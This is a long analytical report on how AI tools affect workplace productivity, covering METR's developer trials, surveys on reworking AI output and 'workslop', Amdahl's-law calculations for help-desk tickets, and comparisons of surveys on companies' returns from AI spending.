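The slowdown METR measured in early 2025 does not apply to the tools developers use now. The second trial already pointed towards a gain, and larger datasets also show one. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but not all of the gain reached the finished software, partly because colleagues took longer to review code that agents had helped write.

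METR has also tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 30 November 2026) gave all participants the same job, making a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could withhold tasks where AI helps most. But the pilot compares two models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it.

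Output records are another way to check what people say. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this means for the total output of a researcher who used to spend half the day writing code, using a standard economic model:

gain in total output = (gain in code output)^(share of time that went on code)

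If code output rises eightfold and coding is half of the job, the total gain in the model is the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. The total rises much less than the code because the model assumes that AI does nothing for the other half of the job. Kwa gives three reasons why the true figure could be lower. AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing, people may write code of little use because it now takes less effort, and they may write more than they need because it has become fun. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a rough figure that Kwa takes from the first trial, the gain falls to about 2 times.

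Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, while the median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey was 4. The two figures aren't fully comparable because Kwa counts only AI's help with coding, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. But the figures suggest that people using current tools overestimate a real gain, whereas the developers in early 2025 believed they had gained when they had not.

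METR also estimates that Anthropic as a whole is improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can see only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

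None of these studies compares people's beliefs with their results on the same tasks. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* included no repeat of the developer trial, so the size of the perception gap with current tools is unknown.

### What this means for help desks and offices

The 19% slowdown and the gap of about 40 percentage points were measured among experts working on large, old programs with the tools of early 2025. Technicians who handle password resets and VPN faults do shorter, more repetitive work, much of it covered by help articles. Support staff in the earlier field studies finished chats faster with AI, and people in the Copilot trial spent less time on email.

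However, everyone finds it hard to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. In office work, the British department's diaries put the time saved on emails far above what its very small timed test found, an error in the same direction. The help desk's most experienced technicians are probably the closest match to METR's developers, because both groups know things about their systems that nobody has written down, and the best support staff in the customer-service studies gained little or nothing from AI.

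Selection can bias a company's own figures in either direction. The most enthusiastic users stayed out of METR's second trial, which made AI look less useful. The British government's survey made it look more useful because enthusiastic users were the most likely to answer. A pilot made up of volunteers also overstates the benefit, while a trial that takes the assistant away from people who rely on it may understate the benefit if those people decline to take part.

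A help desk can avoid much of this. The ticketing system already records when work starts and stops, and technicians usually can't choose which tickets to submit to a trial. The company could hide the assistant on a random half of tickets for a month, then compare handling times and the share of tickets that users reopen. It could also ask the technicians how much time they think they saved and compare their answers with the measured difference, to learn how far to trust their estimates on work that the system doesn't time.

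Office work is harder to measure because people choose many of their own tasks, and few of those tasks have a recorded start and end. Workers also still have to check what AI produces. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the organisation sets for its employees. If a company can only ask its office staff, it should ask about value. One of METR's questions is how long it would have taken, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. People still have to imagine working without AI, but the question discourages them from counting time saved on work with little value, such as 116 hours on a website that nobody needed.

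## What happens to the time that AI saves?

Even when AI saves a worker time, the company may get no extra output. The worker may spend some of that time correcting what the AI wrote, and colleagues may have to fix the remaining mistakes. The finished work can then sit in a queue for someone who is no faster than before. If any time remains, the worker may put it into another task or go home earlier.

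### Checking and correcting

Workday's *Beyond Productivity* (2026) estimates that people spend about 37% of the time that AI saves on rework, which means checking, correcting or redoing AI output. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, commissioned Hanover Research to survey 3,200 people online in November 2025. Half were directors or above, and half were managers or below. All worked full-time at organisations with at least 150 employees and $100 million in yearly revenue, and all used AI or encountered it in their daily work.

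Each person estimated how many hours a week AI saved them on their own tasks, and how many hours they spent "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others". Workday took the middle of each range that people chose, added up the hours and divided one total by the other:

rework share = hours spent fixing AI output from others ÷ hours saved on one's own tasks

The 37% covers only the time people spend correcting output from others, not their own AI drafts. People may have subtracted the time they spent checking their own drafts when they estimated the hours they saved, but if they didn't, the 37% leaves it out.

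Workday also says that only 14% of employees consistently come out ahead. It sorted people into four types by how much time they saved and how much they spent fixing AI output, and the 14% are probably those who saved a lot and spent little on fixing. The figure probably doesn't mean that the other 86% lose time, since employees as a whole keep 63% of their savings.

Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 Americans who use AI at work. Boulette (2026), in *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop*, reports that respondents spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output, yet 92% said that AI made them more productive. Staff in engineering, IT and data averaged five hours, and those in sales and customer support averaged three. Respondents named data analysis more often than any other task as needing heavy correction, and short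 replies to customers are probably quicker to check.

The time workers spend correcting AI is a poor measure of how badly it performs, because people who use it more also correct it more. Workers whose employers had trained them to use AI spent five hours a week on corrections, compared with two hours for untrained workers. But 94% of the trained workers said AI made them more productive, and 69% of the untrained workers said the same.

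The largest estimate of rework comes from *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) by Glean, which sells an AI assistant that searches a company's documents. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Glean surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mainly on computers. They said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours "botsitting", which includes giving the AI background information, supervising it, fixing its errors and switching between tools. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* concludes that this work takes up more than half of the saved time.

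That conclusion probably counts some costs twice, because a worker who says AI saves 11 hours may have already subtracted the time spent writing instructions and fixing the results. Glean also reports that botsitting takes up 37% of the time people spend with AI, a figure unrelated to Workday's 37%.

Wrike (2026), which sells project-management software, reported in December that people spend a third of the time AI saves reviewing and correcting its output. In the same research, 61% of respondents said fixing AI errors takes at least as long as doing the work by hand.

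All four companies sell something they say would help. Workday recommends redesigning jobs and training staff, Zapier recommends "orchestration" tools like its own, and Glean recommends giving AI better access to company information. They gain from reporting both that AI saves a lot of time and that customers waste much of it. Their figures for time spent on corrections are probably more reliable than their figures for time saved, because the developers in METR's first trial were accurate about time spent on corrections but wrong about time saved. But those developers were reporting on single tasks, which are easier to remember than a whole week.

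One reason checking takes time is that it has no natural end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when something they are writing is finished. Someone checking an AI draft doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

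Workers can save time by not checking AI output. In Glean's survey, 69% of AI users admitted handing over work that they had not verified, didn't fully understand or couldn't confidently defend. A company with very little rework may therefore have good tools, or staff who leave errors for others to find.

### Work passed on to colleagues

Researchers at BetterUp, a leadership-coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for content that "appears polished but lacks real substance", according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). The Harvard Business Review published their study in September 2025. For example, a technician might ask an AI assistant to summarise an outage and forward the summary to the network team without reading it. The summary reads well but doesn't say which building lost its connection. The technician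 saves ten minutes, but a network engineer spends an hour identifying the building.

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports on an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to deal with. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

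These two costs agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop. For 4,000 of 10,000 employees, $186 a month comes to $8.9 million a year. Averaged over all 10,000, the cost is about $74 a month each. Assuming an hour of a desk worker's time costs $45, that is about an hour and 40 minutes a month, or 1% of working time. Workslop would therefore cancel a third of a 3% time saving, a much smaller loss than readers might expect from the headline figure.

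Even that figure is uncertain. Futurism noted that the survey was still running when the researchers published. The respondents estimated their own lost time, and many must have guessed whether a colleague had used AI at all. They may also blame AI for any bad document that reads smoothly. The survey doesn't compare this lost time with what people lost to bad human work before ChatGPT, and only the increase can be attributed to AI. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells a coaching platform as the remedy.

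The basic mechanism is still believable, and a later poll with a different sponsor found something similar. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 53% of AI users received AI work from colleagues that needed substantial correction at least once a month, and about 45% spent an hour or more a week reviewing or fixing it. Hubstaff did not weight the answers to match the workforce, and this poll also has no comparison with the years before AI.

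A company that measures each person's speed separately will miss this cost. In the outage example, the technician saves ten minutes but the network engineer spends an extra hour, and may not record why.

### The steps that AI doesn't speed up

Most jobs have several steps, and AI may help with only some of them. A rule from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, gives the effect on the whole job. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, then

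overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If the original time is 1, the part that AI doesn't help with still takes 1 − p. The rest used to take p and now takes p ÷ s. The new time is the sum of the two, and the speed-up is 1 divided by the new time.

Suppose a support ticket takes 30 minutes, 9 of which (30%) go to drafting the reply. If an AI assistant makes the drafting twice as fast, the ticket takes 25.5 minutes, 15% less than before, and the technician can close about 18% more tickets an hour (30 ÷ 25.5 ≈ 1.18).

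| What AI does | Time per ticket | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Makes drafting twice as fast | 25.5 minutes | 1.18 |
| Makes drafting ten times as fast | 21.9 minutes | 1.37 |
| Makes drafting instant | 21 minutes | 1.43 |
| Makes drafting and diagnosis, together 70% of the time, twice as fast | 19.5 minutes | 1.54 |

Even an assistant that writes every reply instantly can't get the ticket below 21 minutes, because the technician still has to find the fault and fix it. A modest improvement across most of the job saves more time than a perfect tool for one part of it. If the technician spends two minutes reading each draft before sending it, the time in the first row rises from 25.5 to 27.5 minutes, and the speed-up falls from 1.18 to 1.09.

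The Alibaba trial fits this rule. Access to the assistant cut the time staff took to identify a problem by 7.9% but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. If nothing else in the chat changed, identifying the problem took up about a seventh of the chat time.

The formula applies to one person's working time, but tickets also wait for other people. Suppose a help desk has a backlog, and its technicians send 18 permission changes a day to a security team that can approve 20. Once the technicians work 1.18 times as fast, they send about 21. The help desk's measured output rises by 18%, but the company completes only 11% more changes, and the security team's queue grows by about one request a day. The employees who asked for access may wait longer than before.

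Software teams have the best data on such queues. CircleCI, a company that runs automated checks on new code, analyzed 28 million batches of checks, according to an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly. The number of batches rose by 59%, but the median team got 7% less work into its main branch, the shared code from which it releases software. The share of attempts that passed fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. The 59% appears to cover all teams together, so a few very active teams could account for much of the gap between the overall rise and the median team's decline. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows that team down any more, but verification, review and security now do.

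AI can also help at the step where work piles up, for example by doing a first pass of code review or approving standard permission changes under fixed rules. A company that wants to finish more work will usually gain more from this than from speeding up the earlier steps further.

### What people do with the time

In Hubstaff's poll, 39% of AI users said they used the time they saved to finish work earlier, which was the most common answer. Another 26% said they did additional tasks, and 15% said little had changed. Finishing early benefits the worker but doesn't increase output.

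Many savings may also be too small to use. A technician who saves four and a half minutes on each ticket doesn't get a long block of free time, and may just work at a slightly easier pace. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent AI users reported spending less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

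When Workday asked leaders where the gains from AI went, 53% chose more strategic tasks, 45% a lighter workload for employees, and 32% more output without extra staff. They could choose several answers, so it is hard to tell how much time went to each. In Hubstaff's poll, 46% of AI users said their employers expected them to handle more work after they started using AI, and only 5% reported a lighter load.

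Some people respond to faster tools by working more. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months in 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees, and the Harvard Business Review published their early findings in 2026. The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. According to Fortune (2026), Ye regularly watched people at work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations.

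Ye told Laura Counts of the university's business school that work became more intense in three ways. People took on tasks that had belonged to someone else or that nobody would have tried. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they had fewer real breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Most of this was voluntary, and people often enjoyed it at the time. Looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off.

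Ye worries that managers will come to treat the extra effort as normal, and that tired people make worse decisions and more mistakes. The study is good evidence of how this can happen, because Ye saw it develop over months, but it can't show how common the pattern is. Staff at a small technology company may be unusually keen on new tools, and the study had no similar company without AI for comparison. Ye and Ranganathan described their research as still in progress.

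Larger datasets also link AI use with longer workdays. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on an analysis by ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computers. Between April and September 2026, ActivTrak recorded the activity of more than 9,100 employees at over 450 companies. People who didn't use AI were active for 7.6 hours a day, and heavy users for 8.4 to 9.1 hours. But people with too much to do have the most reason to try AI, so heavy users might work longer days even if AI had no effect.

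Such comparisons can mislead, as the findings on email show. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that AI users' time on email doubled and their focused work sessions fell by 9%. The randomised Copilot trial found an 11% drop in email time per licence. Although it tested older tools, it is better evidence of how an assistant affects a given worker's email.

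If AI lengthens the working day, output can rise without a gain in productivity. Someone who used to finish 40 tasks in 40 hours and now finishes 44 in 44 hours still completes one an hour. The company will see 10% more work for the same salary and may credit the tool, because its records rarely include unpaid overtime.

### From hours saved to extra output

A rough calculation can combine these steps:

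extra output = hours saved × (1 − share lost to rework) × share of the rest that goes into extra work

For example, a worker might save 5 hours in a 40-hour week, or 12.5%. If rework takes up 37% of the saved time, the average in Workday's survey, 3.15 hours remain. If half of that goes into extra work, the company gains about 1.6 hours of work, or 4% of the week. The 5 hours and the half are assumptions, and the 37% comes from one survey, so the result could be very different for a particular company.

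The table changes one number at a time and keeps the other two as they were.

| Change | Extra work per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 hours | 3.9% |
| AI saves 1.5 hours, the average for Korean users in Suh and Oh's survey | 0.5 hours | 1.2% |
| AI saves 11 hours, as in Glean's survey | 3.5 hours | 8.7% |
| Rework takes a third, as in Wrike's research | 1.7 hours | 4.2% |
| Rework takes 58%, from Glean's 6.4 hours out of 11 | 1.0 hours | 2.6% |
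| None of the remaining time goes into extra work | 0 hours | 0% |
| All of the remaining time goes into extra work | 3.2 hours | 7.9% |

The share of saved time that goes into extra work matters most. The gain can be anywhere from zero to almost 8% depending on that share, and both extremes are realistic. The ten-person help desk in the earlier example got no extra output from its faster technicians, while a support centre with customers always waiting can turn nearly every saved minute into another chat. This share also has the least evidence behind it, because Hubstaff's 26% counts people who took on extra tasks, and they may have spent few hours on them.

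The number of hours saved matters almost as much, but a company can measure it with a trial. Five hours is well above what most workers report. In a March 2026 US Census Bureau survey cited by EconoTimes, only 15% of workers who had used AI on the job in the previous week said it had saved them more than four hours. Rework matters least here, although it gets most of the attention in these surveys. Going from the lowest estimate of rework to the highest lowers the result only from 4.2% to 2.6%.

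The 4% figure also depends on the assumption that an extra hour is as valuable as an average one. That is doubtful, because METR's survey found smaller gains in value than in speed.

Finally, the calculation applies to someone who uses AI a lot, and many employees don't. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer and found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly, and that 33% use it at least monthly and save at least an hour a week. The 9% of workers who save eight hours or more account for over half of the hours saved. If a third of a company's staff each produced 4% more and the rest produced the same as before, the company's output would rise by about 1.3%.

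## What have companies got back for their spending on AI?

Most companies have not seen a clear effect of AI on their sales or profits, although some report savings in particular departments. The large surveys differ widely on how many companies have benefited, mainly because their questions and respondents differ.

Return on investment is the money gained from a purchase, less its cost, as a share of that cost:

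return on investment = (money gained − cost) ÷ cost

The ten-person help desk in the earlier example pays $6,000 a year for its AI assistants. If it saves $60,000 by leaving one technician's job unfilled, the return is 900%. If the technicians are just as fast but nobody leaves and the company finds no other use for the saved time, it gets no money back, and the return is −100%.

### How many companies use AI, and what they spend

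A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. A year earlier the Census figure was 18%, but at almost the same time Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of American companies were using AI.

Much of this gap comes from how each survey counts companies. The Census figure gives every business the same weight, and most businesses are tiny. Yotzov and colleagues weight American companies by number of employees, so a firm with 1,000 staff counts a hundred times as much as one with ten. They also showed executives a list of technologies that included robots and self-driving vehicles. Across their four countries, 69% of companies used at least one of these technologies, but only 41% used language models to generate text, the technology behind help-desk and office assistants.

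Many executives who use AI don't use it much. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives, mostly chief executives and finance directors, how much they used it themselves. In a typical week 28% didn't use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, and 7% used it for more than five hours. The average was 1.5 hours, close to the 1.8 hours that American employees reported.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, also found that many companies use AI without having spread it widely. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one department or function. Only 44%, up from 38% a year earlier, said their organisation is scaling AI, meaning it has moved beyond experiments and pilots. About two in ten said their organisation is scaling AI agents.

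Small companies mostly pay for subscriptions, while large ones also pay for hardware and for fitting AI to their own systems. Spending figures are usually shares of a budget rather than sums of money. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) reported in September that department heads had spent an average of 12% of their 2025 budgets on AI, and that 85% planned to spend more in 2026. In McKinsey's survey, 28% of respondents said AI took more than a tenth of their organisation's technology budget.

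At that level, AI has to bring in a lot of money before profit rises. The company in the example makes a profit of $5 million. If it spent $4 million a year on IT and 12% of that on AI, its AI bill would be $480,000, which is 80 times the cost of the help desk's licences and nearly a tenth of the company's profit.

Some companies can't work out their return on AI because they don't know what they spend on it. Gartner found that about 11% of organisations didn't know what their department had spent on AI in 2025. The technology news site TechInformed cites a KPMG survey of 204 American business leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, in which only 26% had a full, up-to-date view of their AI running costs.

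### What executives in four countries report

*Firm Data on AI* is the best survey of the effect on whole companies. The researchers worked with central banks in three of the countries, which helped persuade executives to answer. In the American and British surveys, staff recruit executives by phone, confirm their identities and don't pay them, which keeps out impostors who fill in online surveys for money. These executives' answers about sales and staffing have also closely tracked official statistics over the years.

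Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked executives how AI had affected the volume of sales per employee over the past three years. They could choose a large increase (more than 5%), a small increase, no impact, a small decrease or a large decrease. On average, 89% chose no impact. More than 90% also said that AI had not changed the number of people they employed.

To turn these answers into an average, the researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average gain was 0.29% over three years. It was 0.24% in the United States and Germany, 0.29% in Britain and 0.49% in Australia.

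The average is sensitive to the 2.5% assigned to small changes. Suppose that 89 of 100 companies report no impact, nine a small gain, one a large gain and one a small loss. The average is then 0.28%, close to the published figure. If the small changes were 1% each, the average would be 0.16%. An executive who believes AI has added something but hasn't measured the gain will probably choose "small increase" whether it is 0.2% or 4%.

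### What "no impact" can hide

The 89% of companies that reported no impact include some that don't use AI. If all the non-users answered "no impact", the 11% that reported a change come from the 69% that use AI, so about one AI-using company in six has noticed an effect. The average gain among users would then be about 0.4%.

It also includes companies with gains too small for an executive to notice. The help desk's 900% return raises the company's sales per employee by only 0.2%, which an executive looking at the whole company would reasonably call no impact.

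Some savings from AI never appear in sales per employee. If AI lets a company cancel a contract with an outside call centre, its costs fall and profit rises, but its sales and its own headcount stay the same. Sales per employee also stay the same if staff use the time AI saves to do better work or to stop working in the evenings, unless customers buy more as a result.

Gains and losses in different departments can also cancel out, as when a sales team drafts proposals faster but the legal team spends longer correcting them. The question covers three years, and many companies started using AI only recently. In Britain, the share of companies using it rose from 61% to 71% during 2025.

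Employees see a slightly larger effect than executives do, but both groups' estimates are small. About 3,000 American workers answered the same questions, and their average estimate of the past gain was 0.49%, twice the American executives' 0.24%. Workers know more than executives about their own tasks but less about the company's sales, so it isn't obvious whose estimate is more accurate.

### What the same executives expect

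Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise sales per employee by an average of 1.4%, about five times the gain they report so far. They expect 2.3% in the United States, 1.9% in Britain and 0.9% in Germany and Australia. Only a minority of the companies expect any gain, with 25% expecting a small one and 12% a large one, while 60% expect no impact. The executives also expect AI to cut employment by 0.7%. In a follow-up question, some of the British companies that expected cuts said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than from more people leaving.

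Yotzov and colleagues argue that these executives forecast well, based on a comparison of past sales forecasts with what happened a year later. Companies that forecast faster growth did grow faster, but a company that forecast ten percentage points more growth than another grew by only about five points more. The forecasts are therefore a better guide to which companies will do well than to how well they will do. The comparison also covers only sales growth, which executives have years of practice at predicting, whereas most have little experience of predicting the effects of AI.

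*Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Report of November 2026, which draws on the same panel of British companies. The companies now estimate that AI has added about 0.5% to productivity over three years, up from an estimate of 0.29% the year before. They expect it to add about 0.9 percentage points a year over the next three years, up from roughly 0.6 in the previous round.

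The Bank concluded that most of the recent rise in British productivity came from companies hiring fewer people for reasons other than AI, such as higher employment costs. It also estimated that AI accounted for just under a fifth of Britain's economic growth since the start of 2026, but mainly through building and installing it rather than using it.

### Effects on profit and costs

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit (profit before interest and tax). The share was about the same in 2025, although more organisations were scaling AI by 2026.

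The gains may have grown even though the percentage stayed flat. The 37% includes every organisation that reported any gain, so it would not change if all of them doubled their savings. Chance variation could also hide a rise of two or three points in samples of this size. But the share of respondents who reported large gains did not rise either. As in 2025, about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant.

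Many respondents may not know how AI has affected their company's profit, though 80% of those who use AI said it had made them more productive. Among those who use it in their own work, more than a quarter were middle managers or staff who manage no one. They can say whether AI seems to help them, but few would see the figures needed to trace that to profit.

More people report gains in particular departments. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in service operations, which include customer support, 38% said it had cut that department's costs in the past year, most often by 10% or less. Among those whose organisations use it in IT, 28% reported lower IT costs. A 5% cut in a support centre's costs is a real saving, but it would barely change a large company's profit.

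Organisations can also save money by not buying software, though this saving is easy to miss because it involves no payment. About a third of respondents (32%) said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. The organisation avoids the licence fee but has to maintain the software itself.

Savings on staff have been smaller than organisations expected. In 2025, 32% of survey respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. In 2026, 14% said that it had, and 39% expected it to in the following year. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part doesn't explain it.

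PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries for its 29th Global CEO Survey, published in January 2026. Thirty per cent said that AI had raised revenue in the previous 12 months and 26% that it had lowered costs, including 12% who reported both. The other 56% reported neither. These figures don't show how much the 44% with some benefit gained.

The gains seem very uneven. TechInformed describes a separate PwC analysis of 1,217 organisations, in which the top fifth received 74% of the returns from AI. On those figures, organisations in the top fifth gained about 11 times as much on average as the rest. A typical company should therefore expect less than the average gain. But PwC calculated the returns from self-reported gains, so some of the top fifth may only have given more generous estimates.

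### Why the percentages don't match

Gartner's September survey measured how widely organisations had adopted AI, not what they had earned from it. Gartner surveyed 1,303 people between January and April 2026, all at organisations with at least $50 million in annual revenue. Only 22% of the organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or taken what Gartner calls an "AI-first approach". That is half McKinsey's 44%, but as TechInformed points out, the two surveys cover different populations and define scaling differently.

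| Survey | Who answered | What a "yes" means | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in four countries | AI changed sales per employee over three years | 11% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels in 97 countries | AI contributed to operating profit | 37% |
| PwC | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries | AI raised revenue or cut costs over 12 months | 44% |
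| Gartner | 1,303 people at organisations with at least $50 million in revenue | The organisation has scaled AI successfully | 22% |

The same company could honestly give different answers to these surveys. Suppose the company with the ten-person help desk leaves one technician's job unfilled. Its profit rises by $54,000, or about 1%, so it counts as a "yes" for McKinsey if the person answering knows about the saving. It also counts as a "yes" for PwC, because its costs fell. Its sales per employee hardly change, so it would probably answer "no impact" to Yotzov and colleagues. Gartner would not count it as having scaled AI, because only one department uses the assistant.

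The samples differ too. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and Yotzov and colleagues found that larger companies in Britain are more likely to use AI. People with something to report may also be more willing to answer a consultancy's survey about AI. The central-bank panels largely avoid this problem because their members joined to answer questions about sales, prices and jobs. The 11% is the most reliable figure in the table for the effect on an ordinary company, though it misses small gains and savings that don't affect sales.

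Gartner also compared high and low performers in its survey. It defines high performers as organisations that constantly track returns, manage their AI projects as a group, and regularly move money away from disappointing ones. They reported positive returns on 81% of their AI projects, while low performers didn't know the return on 29% of theirs. Tracking returns is sensible, but Gartner's figures can't show that it caused the better results. A company that cancels its failures will tend to have a higher share of successes among its remaining projects, even if it is no better at choosing them.

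### What IT departments got

Gartner (2026) also surveyed 782 leaders in infrastructure and operations, who run companies' servers, networks and service desks, about their AI projects in November and December 2025. Only 28% of the projects fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, while 20% failed outright. Of the leaders, 77% reported at least one success and 57% at least one failure, so at least a third had experienced both.

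The remaining 52% of projects fell somewhere in between, and it would be wrong to count them as failures, because a project could miss its target and still pay for itself several times over. If a company expects an assistant to cut ticket times by 40% and it cuts them by 15%, the project may still be well worth the price. Melanie Freeze, a research director at Gartner, said that many of the leaders who had failures had expected too much, too fast.

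Failures were most common in automatic repair, in systems meant to fix themselves, and in AI agents that manage work across several systems. In tests on real IT problems, too, finding a fault was easier than repairing it safely. The leaders were describing projects that began in 2025 or earlier, and AI agents have become much better at repairs since then. Better models would help less with the other causes that leaders named. Among those with setbacks, 38% blamed a lack of skills and 38% blamed poor or missing data.

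IT service management, the work of handling requests and incidents, including at the help desk, was the most common source of AI successes, cited by 53% of the leaders. This seems to conflict with Gartner's September survey, in which 54% of senior leaders were pursuing service desk automation but it was not among the three IT uses with the most positive returns. Those were managing IT equipment and costs (40%), generating artificial data (28%) and writing code (23%), so service desk automation must have scored no higher than 23%.

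Gartner doesn't say whether these are shares of all leaders or only of those who had tried each use, but they are probably the latter. While 44% of leaders were pursuing code writing, fewer were pursuing managing equipment and costs. If 40% of all leaders had gained from managing equipment and costs, nearly everyone who tried it would have succeeded.

If so, the two surveys are compatible. Suppose 100 companies try AI on the service desk and 20 get a positive return, while 20 companies try it on controlling IT costs and eight get one. The service desk then accounts for 20 of the 28 successes because more companies tried AI there, even though a company that tries cost control is twice as likely to succeed.

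The two surveys also asked different people. IT managers may call a project a success if technicians use it and tickets close faster, while a finance chief may want a smaller budget. As TechInformed notes, Gartner's September announcement doesn't define a positive return, so a project that earned back slightly more than it cost may count the same as one that earned ten times as much.

Gartner, which sells advice on how to run AI projects, found that successful leaders tended to build AI into systems that staff already used (33%) and to have senior executives' full support (26%). Building the assistant into the ticketing system very probably helps, because technicians don't have to open another program. Executive support is harder to interpret, since executives are also more likely to support a project that is already going well.

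### The claim that 95% of projects return nothing

The most famous figure on AI returns comes from a much weaker study. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, July 2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, despite $30 billion to $40 billion of spending. It was published by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents to work together. News reports often turned the figure into a claim that 95% of AI projects fail.

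The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these was a random sample. Even if the 52 organisations had been chosen at random, three successes among them would be consistent with a true success rate of about 1% to 16%. The figures came from interviews rather than company accounts, and the researchers described them as directionally accurate.

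The 95% figure also depends on a demanding definition of success. A tool counted only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the summary, "zero return" therefore included tools that repaid their cost with a modest saving and tools whose effect nobody had measured.

The figure also covers only one kind of tool, AI built for a particular task or fitted into a company's own systems. For these tools, 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 40% that never looked into such a tool and another 40% that looked but never tried one. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded:

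5% ÷ 20% = 25%

This is close to the 28% of projects that fully succeeded in Gartner's survey of IT operations, although the two studies count different things. *The GenAI Divide* reported that about 40% of organisations had successfully used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Staff at more than 90% of the companies also regularly used their own chatbot accounts for work, and the 95% calculation would not include any gain from those accounts.

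Project NANDA also had a stake in how the failures were explained. Challapally and colleagues blamed most of them on tools that don't remember or learn from their users, and recommended AI agents that do, which is the kind of system the project wants to connect. Their diagnosis may still be right, since an assistant that forgets every correction is frustrating to use. But conference polls and 52 interviews can't establish a failure rate for the whole economy, and a company deciding whether to buy a help-desk assistant should give the 95% figure almost no weight.

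## Do executives rate the gains higher than the evidence does?

Most executives don't claim that AI has done much for their company so far. But those who do report gains often give figures that are hard to reconcile with their other answers or with what their staff say. They could be overrating what AI has already done for the company, how much it helps their staff, or what it will do over the next few years.

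### Two estimates from the same executives

The best evidence on past gains comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey designed to address the question in two ways. The survey covered nearly 750 senior financial executives in the United States, most of them chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. About 600 belong to the panel of the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The median company had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue.

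The researchers asked how the company's use of AI had changed a list of outcomes over the previous 12 months. One was output per worker, and the answer to that is the reported gain. Two others were revenue and total employment, which the researchers combined into an implied gain:

implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

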